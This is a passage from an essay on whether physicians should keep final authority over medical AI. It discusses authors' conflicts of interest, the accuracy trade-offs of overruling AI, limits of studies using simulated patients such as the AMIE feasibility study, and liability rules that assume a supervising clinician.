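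Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Some of their evidence also puts doctors at a disadvantage. In one comparison, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians could not use colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a more cautious 2026 review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone and called the evidence highly uncertain.

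A doctor who overrules a program improves on its accuracy only if she is right more often than the program when they disagree. If she is right less often, overruling it leads to more wrong answers, however careful she is.

But mistakes differ in how much harm they do. The intensive care doctors who would have stopped most of the unsafe doses would also have stopped more than a quarter of the safe ones. Stopping a safe dose might cause a short delay, while letting an unsafe one through could kill the patient. So a hospital could have good reason to keep having doctors check the AI's advice, even if that lowered the share of correct decisions.

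### Real patients, missing information and responsibility

The physician Sumant Ranji replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies behind the essay measure single steps, such as making a diagnosis, and often use simulated patients. He pointed to the Nairobi trial, in which AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote but did not clearly help their patients. The trial is a good reason not to treat better test scores as better care. But clinicians made the decisions in both groups, so it doesn't show that doctors should keep the final say.

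Written cases also contain information that somebody has already collected. In practice, a patient may not mention an important symptom until a doctor asks, and a doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath before they start talking. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists several studies in which LLMs matched or beat clinicians, but warns that most relied on simulated or neatly structured cases and do not establish safety in real care.

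Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this objection in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. One hundred patients at a Boston clinic described their problem to Google's AMIE in a text chat before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know who had written each list and plan found no clear difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

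The clinicians received AMIE's chat and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, so the study did not compare AI with unaided doctors. Clinicians also had the advantage of speaking to the patient in person or by video or phone, while AMIE had only the chat. The study excluded emergencies, mental health problems and patients whose main language was not English. It shows that AI can collect useful information from some real patients, but not that AI could safely treat them alone.

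In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's John Whyte objected to the essay by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many patients would probably say no, but that doesn't show whether a doctor or an LLM would treat them better. Emergency chest pain is also a hard case for AI because someone has to examine the patient and be ready to act. The essay's claim is about cognitive tasks, so a fairer test would be deciding whether to renew a stable patient's blood pressure tablets.

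Responsibility is a separate obstacle. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary of the essay that regulation and liability are based on having a supervising human, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Lawmakers and insurers could change these rules, but somebody would still have to be responsible for the AI's mistakes. At present that is often the doctor, who may be blamed for accepting a wrong recommendation even if she would have made more mistakes relying on her own judgement.
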